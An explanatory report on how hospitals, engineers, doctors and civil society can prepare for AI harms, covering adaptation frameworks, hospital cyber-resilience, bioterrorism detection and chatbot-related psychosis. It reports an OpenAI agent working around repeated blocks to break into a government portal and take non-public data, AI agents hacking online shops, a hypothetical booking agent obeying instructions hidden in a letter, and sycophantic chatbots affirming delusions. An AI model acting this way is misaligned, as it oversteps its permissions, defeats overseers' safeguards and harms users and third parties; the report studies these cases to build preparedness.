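# How doctors, teachers, engineers and civil society can help prepare for AI risk

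## What preparedness for AI risk means and who can take part

Preparedness for artificial intelligence (AI) risk is what people and institutions do before an AI system causes harm so that they notice the harm sooner, suffer less damage and recover faster. The idea comes from disaster management. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) glossary entry *Preparedness* (2017) defines the word as the knowledge and capacities that governments, response organisations, communities and individuals develop to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. Preparedness includes contingency plans, stockpiles, training and field exercises. Ordinary people therefore have a part in it, but UNDRR adds that this work needs formal institutional, legal and budgetary support.

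Most proposals for reducing AI risk address governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many other people can also notice or reduce harm. Front-line professionals, such as nurses, teachers and water engineers, work directly with the people or systems that a harm would reach first. Civil society consists of organised groups that are neither government nor business, such as unions, professional bodies, charities, faith groups and campaigns. Front-line professionals and civil society groups are all non-government actors, meaning that they act without state authority.

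### The harms, and one event of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider disruption of society. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Its gravest forms are cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, but criminals also use AI for deception and fraud, including scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Malfunctions include errors that nobody catches, which can cause services that rely on AI to fail. They also include loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot readily correct them. Wider disruption includes the risk that people may lose their jobs as AI takes over their work.

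Some of this is already routine. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it disrupted malicious operations in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker attacked online shops in four countries using AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using software tools. According to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, the hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, typically after about 23 hours of probing. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who watched it happen, estimated the cost at roughly $5,000, or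 $50 for each successful break-in.

The known damage was modest. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that the intruder had reached sensitive information, and Reuters could not establish how much data the intruder took from the other companies. But one person with a few thousand dollars and no staff had carried out an attack on a scale that would once have required a team.

### Preparedness and prevention at the source

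Prevention at the source means changing which AI systems companies build or release. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type, release a system in stages or close a criminal's account. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish these measures from adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without limiting the capability itself or how widely it spreads. They compare the two to climate policy, where cutting emissions reduces warming, and adaptation, such as building flood defences, limits the damage from warming that still happens.

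Preparedness is the part of adaptation that comes before a harm rather than after it. It includes arrangements that only take effect later, such as a backup that a hospital makes in March and needs in October.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why prevention at the source will not be enough. First, training gets cheaper, so more organisations can build a capable model and governments find it harder to monitor them all. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail because users get around them with prompts or strip them from models whose files they can download. Third, restrictions also limit legitimate uses. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a medical student. The October hacker's campaign illustrates the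 difficulty, as it ran on Cairn, an open-source platform whose author said it "was not designed for hacking attacks".

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to prevention at the source, and they concede that some harms may be permanent if society falls behind even briefly. The historical analogies also fit adaptation less closely than they appear to. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to their paper, cites road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving helped, but so did seat belts and crumple zones, which are closer to prevention at the source because they changed the car itself.

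### Avoid, defend, remedy: an attack on a hospital

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Prevention at the source acts on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three: *avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or costlier, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* reduces the damage once it has succeeded.

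Hospitals are a natural test of preparedness. Health care suffers more cyberattacks than any other sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, and many attackers now use AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a survey of 1,200 security and IT staff by the security firm Semperis. In the survey, 84% of victims of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, said that the criminals had used AI. The figure relies on victims' own judgement, and they can easily misjudge how an attacker worked.

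A case in schools makes it clearer what such an attack looks like. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, reports that a human apparently chose the objectives while an AI agent ran the commands, read the results and retried whatever failed. Apart from the program that locked the files, the attacker used only legitimate tools, mostly ones that come with Windows. The same method might also be used against a hospital.

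Avoidance is largely a job for states, which can prosecute hackers and agree to pursue them across borders. The hospital can help a little by keeping staff names and contact details off public pages, so that an agent has less information for writing deceptive emails to particular employees.

To defend itself, the hospital assumes that an attack will come. It trains staff to recognise suspicious messages, requires a second proof of identity at login and gives very few people access to the most sensitive records. An intruder like the one in the schools case brings in almost no outside software, so technicians also have to watch for unusual activity in familiar tools.

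Remedy means preparing for the defences to fail. It includes paper procedures, spare equipment, agreements with neighbouring hospitals and rehearsals for restoring systems. In the schools case, the agent tried to reach the backup software through its web interface. A copy of the data that an attacker can reach over the network may be gone when the hospital needs it, which is why Bengio and colleagues list restoration from offline backups among their recovery measures.

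The University of New Mexico's hospitals went through the last stage in a real attack on October 26, 2026, with no reported AI role. Employees received phone alerts to unplug every desktop computer and take their devices off the Wi-Fi, according to Greig's *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (2026). The hospitals diverted ambulances for about two hours, although the system has the state's only top-level trauma centre. They also cancelled dozens of outpatient surgeries and appointments, paid no ransom and had everything running again by Wednesday, according to Greig's follow-up, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (2026). Preparedness seems to have helped, but luck may have contributed. Officials said that the attack had hit only end-user devices and had spared the core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital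 denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026), while the hackers claimed to have accessed 36,000 systems.

The case also shows that a measure's category can depend on which harm is treated as the initial one. Unplugging the desktops is a remedy if the initial harm is the break-in, and a defence if it is the loss of patient care. Bernardi and colleagues accept that people can map the same events onto the chain in several valid ways, and they advise choosing the harm of interest before sorting the measures.

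### From single measures to a resilient society

A list of measures goes out of date as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Put the suitable ones into practice and measure whether they work.

Then the cycle starts again. Non-government actors can contribute at every step. Incident reports inform risk assessments, and a charity can run a pilot reporting scheme before any government does. Teachers and journalists can help people understand what AI systems do. Well-intentioned efforts tend to stall at the third step. Societies, for example, took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

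Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. Bengio and colleagues, in section 3.5 of their report, give the fuller definition, and it is the one to keep in mind. Societal resilience is the ability of a society's institutions and people to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. In a hospital, strong logins help resist an attack, isolated sections of the network let wards keep working during one, offline backups speed recovery, and an incident report helps others adapt. ("Adapt" has a narrower meaning here than in Bernardi's scheme: it refers to changes that leave a system less exposed to the next shock.)

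The parts depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with perfect backups may depend on a laboratory or pharmacy supplier that has none.

Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to prepare for AI harms "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to a cyberattack are fairly mature because organisations needed them long before AI agents. Tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence on how well most other measures, including media literacy teaching, work against AI harms, and what suits one country or language group may not suit another. Bengio and colleagues also see a problem with incentives, because everyone shares the benefits of resilience and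 so each person or company that could pay for it has reason to spend too little.

### Measuring what a society can withstand

Testing would be easier with a way to measure preparedness. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, using indicators for qualities that can't be observed directly. *Vulnerability* means the background conditions that leave a society open to harm, such as heavy dependence on digital services or an overstretched health system. *Coping capacity* is what a society can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and people who know how to repair a network. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term work to reduce future harm, including security standards, training of new specialists and AI literacy, which is the knowledge and habits people need to use, question and judge AI systems and their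 output.

The separation is useful because a place can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A highly digital hospital with excellent technicians is vulnerable to hackers but copes well with an attack. A hospital that still runs on paper has less to lose in an attack but may have nobody to call for help.

When Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, they found gaps in medical stockpiling and in the government's own security practice, but they gave no overall score. They had no agreed level of resilience to compare the country with, and no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They also suggest some crude proxies, such as measuring a country's supply of security professionals by how many people there use GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

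In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (August 2026) extended the framework to AI agents, shifting its focus to how a company that deploys agents affects the resilience of the society around it. Their 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without human approval, whether someone can halt it quickly, whether the company repairs harm to others, and whether it discloses incidents publicly. They tried the method on 21 of Microsoft's public documents. Coverage was strongest where resilience fits the company's product strategy, as with security products, and weaker on firm red lines, emergency shutdown, remediation and incident disclosure. Public documents contain only what a company chooses to publish, so these gaps in disclosure don't necessarily reflect gaps in practice.

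Simons and colleagues also object that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility from the companies that build it to the people who must adjust to it. They found something similar in Microsoft's guidance on recommended use, which leaves customers with much of the responsibility for safe deployment. When a hospital buys an AI agent, that responsibility falls on the hospital and, in effect, on the staff who have to catch the agent's mistakes.

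### Employee, professional, citizen

One person can take part in preparedness as an employee, a member of a profession and a citizen, and these roles can conflict. An employee has duties to an employer, access to its systems and some authority over them. A member of a profession answers to a code of conduct and has public standing that comes from training. A citizen can vote, petition, join a campaign or speak in public like anyone else.

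An engineer who looks after a hospital's clinical software might discover that an AI agent that reads referral letters and books urgent appointments follows instructions hidden in a letter. This example is invented, but the weakness is known. Simons and colleagues describe how an agent may fail to distinguish its user's request from outside text. A malicious letter could move one patient up the queue or push many down it.

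She can act fastest as an employee, by telling her manager, asking for the agent to be switched off and helping staff book appointments by hand. These steps are defence and remedy, but they protect only her own hospital. Other hospitals may run the same product, and her job gives her no authority there.

Through her profession, she can also alert engineers elsewhere and take the matter to her professional body. They have reason to believe her because the flaw is in her area of expertise. That expertise supports a warning that this product is unsafe on a ward, but it lends little weight to her opinion on when AI will surpass human beings.

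As a citizen, she can press for a law that requires vendors to report such flaws, or for stricter rules on which agents companies may release. This is the only role in which she can push for prevention at the source, and it requires no expertise. Being a citizen does not entitle her to publish the hospital's confidential documents, however. If she discloses the danger to a regulator, the press or the public, she becomes a whistleblower, and whether she is protected from dismissal depends on the law where she works. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments protect whistleblowers and set up systems for reporting incidents.

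Now suppose the hospital tells her to keep quiet while the vendor prepares a repair. It has a reason to, since a full public account would teach attackers the method. But if she says nothing, other hospitals will keep running an agent they would switch off if they knew of the danger. It is probably best to warn them about the product and the danger without revealing the method. Whether she can do this without breaking her contract depends partly on the vendor. If the vendor publishes its incidents or pays outsiders who report flaws, she already has a way to report the problem. If it does neither, she may have to choose between her employer's instruction and her professional duty to patients at other hospitals.

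## Noticing and reporting harm early: doctors, nurses and other front-line observers

People who first encounter a new harm are usually less sure of what they are seeing than the engineer who found the flaw in her hospital's AI agent. A doctor may see one patient whose illness doesn't fit the usual pattern, or a teacher may hear a pupil say that a chatbot is the only one who understands. For front-line professionals, early detection means noticing such a case during ordinary work and telling someone who can find out whether there are others.

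Treating a patient is separate from reporting the case, because treatment helps only that patient. A doctor can cure an unusual infection without identifying it, and then nobody warns other people exposed to the same source. Automated surveillance doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem, because software counts symptoms, prescriptions or hospital visits across a region and raises an alarm when the numbers rise above their usual level.

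Biological attacks are the best-documented test of early detection, and AI has made them a more pressing concern. Technology companies are trying to reduce the risk that their models help bioterrorists, according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). If those efforts fail, the first sign of an attack may be a patient in an emergency department.

### Six steps from a patient to a public response

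1. *An unusual case.* Someone falls ill and seeks help. This step fails if the person stays at home.
2. *Suspicion.* A professional considers an unlikely explanation. Often a common illness explains the symptoms well enough, and nobody looks further.
3. *A test.* A laboratory confirms or rules out the suspicion. Nobody may order the right test, or earlier treatment may spoil the result.
4. *A report.* The professional tells the health authorities. Some wait until they are certain, and others don't know whom to call.
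5. *A link between cases.* Someone realises that separate patients have the same problem. This is hard when they go to different hospitals.
6. *A public response.* Authorities warn and protect other people, provided that they judge correctly who is in danger.

The order can vary. A routine test may reveal something that nobody suspected.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American media companies and two senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that people had mostly caught from animals or animal products. The attack infected 22 people, 11 through the lungs and 11 through the skin (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, 2002). Five of those with the lung form died.

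The first patient doctors recognised was a 63-year-old photo editor who entered a Florida hospital on October 2 with fever, vomiting and confused speech, but no cough or skin sores (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002, *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States*). The fluid from around his spine was cloudy and full of white blood cells (Bush, Abrams and colleagues, 2001, *Index Case of Fatal Inhalational Anthrax Due to Bioterrorism*). Larry Bush, an infectious disease specialist, looked at the stained sample himself and suspected anthrax. Kaye and Bush (2018), in *Anthrax*, call this an "old school" approach. Bush is not a neutral source on his own diagnosis, but Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey (2002), in *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*, also credit his alertness and his prompt call to Jean Malecki, the director of the county health department.

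Anthrax was an improbable diagnosis, as Florida had recorded only eight human cases in the 20th century, the last in 1974. The state laboratory confirmed it on October 4. Early detection did not save the editor, who died three days after he was admitted, but it did help the people around him. On October 3, officials had asked his colleagues and their doctors, through the employer, to report any flu-like illness. The next day a medical provider reported a 73-year-old colleague who had been in a Miami-area hospital since October 1. A swab from his nose grew the bacterium, but he had already taken antibiotics, so cultures of his blood and of fluid from his lungs and chest were negative, and laboratories needed more specialised tests to confirm that he had anthrax. He recovered. Investigators found spores on the editor's keyboard and in his office mailbox, and officials recommended antibiotics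 to 1,114 people who had spent time in the building.

By the time the Florida laboratory identified the bacterium, nine people had already fallen ill, including seven in New York and New Jersey with skin anthrax that nobody had recognised. The earliest, a *New York Post* employee, developed symptoms on September 22 and received a laboratory diagnosis on October 19. A seven-month-old baby who had visited the offices of the broadcaster ABC waited 16 days for a diagnosis. Jernigan and colleagues note that doctors could mistake such sores for infected spider bites and treat them without taking a culture. All 11 patients with skin anthrax survived, but the delays were a serious failure of detection because each sore was a clue to an attack in progress.

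The two early New Jersey cases probably mattered most. Both patients were postal workers who had fallen ill in late September, so their cases were evidence that the letters endangered people who merely handled the post. According to *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003), their doctors reported the cases late, after publicity about other patients made them think of anthrax. Laboratory results did not arrive until October 18.

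By then the attacker had sent more letters, postmarked October 9. When staff in a senator's office opened one on October 15, officials quickly gave them antibiotics, and none of them fell ill. But guidance at the time covered only people in direct contact with a contaminated envelope, and investigators did not foresee that sealed letters could infect postal workers. Five mail workers in the Washington area caught the lung form of anthrax, and two died. Four of the five, including both who died, had developed symptoms on October 16. Doctors had detected the attack nearly two weeks earlier, but the response did not yet cover postal workers.

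Recognition improved once doctors knew what to look for. Health departments sent alerts by email and fax and ran training seminars, and news coverage led patients to come forward. About 32,000 people started antibiotics. Buehler and colleagues cite an estimate that the drugs prevented nine cases of the lung form, which is few relative to the number of people treated but close to the 11 cases that occurred.

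Two reviews of the episode point to different remedies. *Bioterrorism* (GAO, 2003), a report by the US Congress's auditing office, found that clinicians lacked training in recognising anthrax. *Death due to bioterrorism-related inhalational anthrax* (Borio, Frank and colleagues, 2001), which described two of the fatal cases, stressed that doctors urgently needed news of what investigators were finding. The New Jersey delay supports the second point, since publicity finally prompted the reports there.

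### Alert clinicians and automated alarms

After the attacks, US health departments invested heavily in automated surveillance and had started it at about 100 sites by May 2003. Buehler and colleagues asked whether it would have detected the outbreak sooner than doctors did. Of the 11 patients with the lung form, seven were admitted to hospital at their first visit. The other four went home with diagnoses such as bronchitis, gastroenteritis or a viral illness, and came back one to three days later. Software that counts early, mild cases would therefore have had few visits to count and little time to detect the outbreak from them. The outbreak was also too small and scattered to trigger a statistical alarm.

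The same records show that early detection depended on routine laboratory work as well as on a brilliant doctor's suspicion. For eight of the 11 patients, an ordinary blood or spinal-fluid culture pointed to anthrax within about a day, and such a culture can do so even if no one suspects the disease. One patient had already gone home when the laboratory saw bacteria in his sample and the hospital called him back. Buehler and colleagues warned that American hospitals were doing fewer basic tests, partly to save money.

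Dembek, Cochrane and colleagues, who built and ran surveillance systems, objected in a 2004 letter, *Syndromic Surveillance*, that readers might conclude that hospital-based systems were ineffective. A handful of cases is indeed a poor test of software designed for large outbreaks. Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, therefore simulated 3,000 large ones and added them to real records of clinic visits around Norfolk, Virginia. Doctors' blood cultures detected the outbreaks after about four days on average. The software's performance depended on how many false alarms its users would accept:

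| False alarms | Outbreaks that software detected before doctors | Average time gained |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 days | 51–59% | About a day |
| One every 40 days | 19–28% | About 8 hours |

Some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could cancel the gain altogether.

Evidence from real outbreaks also favours human observers, though not overwhelmingly. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) examined 1,099 outbreaks that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated between 1988 and 1999. Healthcare providers had reported 25% of them, infection control staff 12% and health departments 30%. In the six outbreaks where investigators considered a deliberate cause, reports took up to 26 days. These figures exclude outbreaks that nobody reported.

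When vaping caused lung injuries in young Americans, clinicians noticed the first cases of respiratory failure and alerted health officials, who then searched surveillance data to measure the problem and find more patients, according to *A Cross-sectional Survey to Assess Awareness of Syndromic Surveillance by Clinicians* (2023). Software is good at counting cases once someone has decided what to count, but harms from a new technology often have no category yet, so an observant person will probably have to notice them first.

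### Can a language model recognise an attack?

Doctors are not very good at noticing harm early without help. When Cosgrove and colleagues gave doctors written cases of anthrax, botulism, plague and smallpox in 2005, the doctors identified the disease correctly 47% of the time. After a teaching module, the figure rose to 79%.

*Frontier large language models and clinical recognition of Category A bioterrorism agents* (March 2026), by the British family doctor Richard Armitage, tests whether AI could help recognise illnesses caused by the agents that the CDC lists as posing the greatest risk. Armitage wrote 18 short patient descriptions, which experts validated. Five described anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox and viral haemorrhagic fever, and 13 described other illnesses with overlapping symptoms. On December 10, 2025, he asked four models for five possible diagnoses per case, ranked by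 likelihood.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro put the correct diagnosis first in all 18 cases. ChatGPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1 did so in 16, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. On the five bioterrorism cases alone, scores ranged from three correct to all five. Unlike Grok, ChatGPT still included the correct diagnosis lower on its list when its first choice was wrong, where a doctor might notice it.

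These scores are high, but the test was very small. A model that was right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. Armitage calls the conditions "idealised", since a written case contains the relevant facts and leaves out the crowded waiting room. No doctors took the same test, and the 2005 results come from different cases, so comparing the scores does not show that AI beats doctors. Newer models have since replaced all four.

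Results are less consistent when the material is messier. *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on published reports of real patients with COVID-19, Zika and mpox. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, while GPT-5 did poorly on mpox. HealthDay (2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the possibilities at the start. This matters because early detection happens while information is still incomplete. However, the models in that study were older, and Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind it, notes that more recent ones generally scored higher.

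The rarity of bioterrorism is a harder problem than a model's accuracy. More than a quarter of Armitage's cases involved a bioterrorism agent, but there were only 37 bioterrorist attacks worldwide between 1981 and 2018. If a tool wrongly ranked such an agent as the most likely cause for one ordinary patient in 1,000, an emergency department with 200 patients a day would get a false alarm about every five days, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A test with thirteen ordinary cases is far too small to detect an error rate that low. For now a model seems most useful when a doctor is already puzzled and wants to know what else to consider.

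Armitage also has two papers in press on training and its ethics, according to his publication list on Manifund, a site that raises money for projects. *Recognising bioterrorism-related acute illness in clinical practice* calls the subject an urgent research priority, and he plans to begin by testing final-year medical students in the UK. *Clinical preparedness activities for bioterrorism* is an ethical analysis. One ethical question is how much teaching time diseases like smallpox should take from other subjects such as sepsis, which students will certainly meet. The best argument for the training is that the habit it teaches also works for natural outbreaks. The 2012 review *Biosurveillance* notes that alert clinicians, working with laboratory technicians, also diagnosed the first US cases of West Nile virus in 1999.

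Nurses need this training too. They are the largest group in the healthcare workforce and are often the first to see a patient, but *Nurses' bioterrorism preparedness* (2026) describes gaps in their knowledge, limited access to exercises and low confidence.

### When the harm comes from a chatbot

Harm from a conversation with a chatbot leaves nothing comparable to the anthrax bacterium, which a laboratory can grow. Armitage (2025), in *Revealing the downsides*, warned about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to affirm whatever a user wants to be true. He imagined a model telling someone in a mental health crisis that stopping antipsychotic medication, or committing suicide, was an excellent idea. OpenAI had recently acknowledged sycophancy in one of its models and taken steps to reduce it.

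Armitage's example was hypothetical, but psychiatrists soon published real cases. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis.

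A case like this is a good reason to look for more cases, but it cannot establish the cause. Nobody can know what would have happened to the same woman without the chatbot. The illness may also have come first, because early psychosis may itself lead a person to stay up all night talking to a chatbot. Doctors also publish striking cases, and the many people who use chatbots without trouble never reach a clinic. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow similar people with different levels of chatbot use and record who was unwell at the start.

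The most useful figures on frequency come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the subject but also has access to the conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share seemed unusually emotionally attached to the chatbot. These figures include people in apparent distress whether or not a chatbot had harmed them. Many would have been unwell anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful.

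Clinicians should ask patients whether they use chatbots, since a patient may not think to mention it, just as many don't mention alcohol. If the patient agrees to show the conversation, the doctor can read what the system wrote instead of relying on a summary. A teacher or school counsellor can ask a pupil the same question and refer them to someone qualified to assess the answer.

### Where to report, and who reads it

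A doctor who suspects an attack with an infectious agent should call the public health authority, which can test samples and trace contacts. Someone who suspects harm from AI can report it in several places, but each serves a narrower purpose.

| Channel | Best suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting schemes run by medical device regulators, such as MedWatch in the US and the Yellow Card scheme in the UK | Faults in AI sold for medical use, such as software that reads scans | A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the definition of a medical device |
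| Hospital and national patient safety systems | Errors during care, such as a false statement in an AI-written discharge letter | Harm that happens at home fits poorly |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group | Making a case visible to researchers and journalists | Its editors cannot compel a company to answer, and most entries rest on press coverage |
| Incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | Following trends across countries | It draws on news reports, so it misses cases that the press has not covered |
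| The developer | Getting a fault repaired | The company decides what to investigate and what to publish |

The developer should usually be told about a dangerous response, because only it can readily check the logs and change the model. But a report that goes only to the developer may never reach other clinicians. Two psychiatrists in different countries could see the same pattern and report it separately, one to the company and the other to a patient safety system, without anyone connecting the cases. Malecki's department in Florida could bring in state and federal investigators within days, but a doctor with a worrying chat log has no equally obvious person to call. Until that changes, professional bodies and medical journals are probably the best places to compare cases.

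Voluntary reports can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often, because most people who notice a problem never report it and nobody knows how many people have used the product in a similar way. Publicity can also increase the number of reports without any increase in harm. It prompted the late anthrax reports in New Jersey, and a widely read story about a chatbot may have the same effect.

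Early reporting brings false alarms. In Palm Beach County, investigators reviewed more than 500 charts from intensive care, followed up six patients closely and found no further anthrax there. Florida's laboratories tested 293 suspicious samples through the end of 2001 without finding another case. Buehler and colleagues accept that authorities must waste some effort to avoid missing a real attack. With chatbots, the larger danger is to the patient, because a doctor who settles too quickly on the chatbot as the explanation may overlook a drug reaction or an illness that was already developing.

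Confidentiality makes chatbot cases particularly awkward to report. Privacy laws commonly let doctors give identifiable information to a public health authority, but not to a public database or a technology company. Removing the name from a chat log may not be enough, because people tell chatbots about their families, jobs and fears, and those details can identify them. Without the patient's consent, a doctor can generally describe only the product, the approximate date, the kind of response and the outcome, and must still check that these details together don't identify the patient. The exact wording would be far more useful to whoever has to repair the system, and a patient who has recovered is free to send it in.

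## Public warning by a profession: doctors on nuclear war and on AI

A profession gives a public warning when its members, speaking as members, tell the public or political leaders about a danger to people well beyond their own clients and urge action against it. Individual doctors may report what happened to one patient, such as a worrying chat log, but doctors have also spoken out together about catastrophes that had not happened and whose victims they could not have treated.

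Expert advice is narrower than a public warning. A specialist answers a decision-maker's question, for example when a health minister asks how much antibiotic to stockpile, and can leave the decision to the minister. When a profession lobbies for its members, it seeks something for itself, such as higher fees, protection from lawsuits or control over who may do its work.

It can be hard to tell lobbying from public warning because a measure that helps doctors can also help patients. A medical association is lobbying if it asks for a law that shields doctors from liability when they follow a faulty AI recommendation. Patients might gain if the law made doctors more willing to use good tools, but the direct benefit goes to doctors. A call for independent safety tests of AI models counts as a public warning, because doctors would gain only what everyone else gains.

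### The argument for a medical warning about AI

The case runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI threatens health.
2. The public trusts doctors.
3. Warnings from trusted people change opinion or policy.
4. Doctors should therefore warn about advanced AI.

Richard Armitage, the family doctor who tested language models on bioterrorism cases, argues in much this way in the funding proposal on Manifund. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because doctors would also have to be right about the danger, and the warning would have to do more good than harm, including any harm to patients' trust in ordinary medical advice.

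AI can threaten health, but that alone does not give doctors anything useful to say about it. Anything that kills many people threatens health, including bad roads and failed harvests. Medical knowledge helps in judging AI risks involving biological weapons, harmful chatbot conversations and failing hospital systems, but it helps little in judging whether an AI system will resist correction.

In *Physicians for AI Safety*, Armitage (2026), the psychiatrist Esha Khurana and the physician Erik Jentzen describe a security breach by an OpenAI agent. On June 18, 2026, while researching public medical spending, the agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It worked around repeated blocks, took non-public information and wrote files to the server. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the responsible agency on September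 10, by email to a public inbox. The three doctors argue that the same behaviour in a prescribing or patient-monitoring system would directly endanger patients. That seems right, but the agent apparently reached no personal information and injured nobody, so the case is evidence of poor control over an agent rather than of harm to health.

Polls support the claim about trust, but trust in American doctors has fallen since 2020. In a December 2024 Gallup poll, 76% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses high or very high, against 53% for doctors and 8% for members of Congress. The figure for doctors had been 77% in 2020. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis et al., 2024) reports that the share of US adults with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell even more, from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. In Britain, a 2023 Ipsos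 poll found that 88% of people trusted nurses to tell the truth, against 85% for doctors and 9% for politicians. These surveys also asked about doctors in general, and people may trust a doctor about their blood pressure but not about AI.

Some of the best evidence that doctors' collective opinion can change behaviour comes from a vaccination experiment. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. The researchers then took a sample of 2,101 people and told a randomly chosen part of it the true figure. The vaccination rate in that group rose about four percentage points above the rate in the rest of the sample, and the difference lasted for months.

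The vaccine experiment worked by correcting a mistaken belief about what doctors think. The same method would work for AI only if most doctors are worried and the public doesn't know it, and nobody has established either. Vaccination is also a medical matter, and a person can act on it alone by making an appointment. Someone who becomes worried about advanced AI has no equally simple step to take, so a change of opinion can reduce risk only through political action. The nuclear campaigns are the main evidence on whether doctors can turn public concern into political action.

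### Baby teeth and the 1963 test ban

In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. It fell on pasture, cows ate the grass and children drank the milk, so some of it ended up in the children's bones and teeth. Researchers can't easily take bone from healthy children, but they could study milk teeth, which fall out by themselves.

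In December 1958 a group of scientists, doctors and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth. The physician Louise Reiss directed the work, which became known as the Baby Tooth Survey, and the biologist Barry Commoner helped found the committee behind it. Families sent in a tooth with details of the child's birth and early diet, and the child received a badge. Volunteers catalogued the teeth, and a laboratory measured the strontium-90 in them. Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Strontium-90 levels had risen among children born in the early 1950s as nuclear testing increased. By 1970 the survey had gathered about 320,000 teeth.

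The survey measured exposure and did not find that any child had fallen ill. Its strength was that it turned a dispute about distant explosions into a measurement of local children, and parents could take part for the price of a stamp.

President Kennedy used the same kind of argument when he presented the test ban treaty on television in July 1963. He spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where they release far less fallout. The ban addressed the hazard Reiss had measured but did little to limit the arms race, and the two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

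It is hard to say how much the evidence from the teeth contributed to the treaty. Thousands of scientists had petitioned against testing, and in 1962 the paediatrician Benjamin Spock appeared in a newspaper advertisement that said he was worried. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The historian Lawrence Wittner, himself a peace activist, gives public protest much of the credit in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997). Kennedy's speech supports this view less than it first appears to, because a president selling a treaty may choose the argument voters like best. It does at least suggest that Kennedy expected a warning about children's health to persuade them.

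### Physicians on both sides of the Cold War

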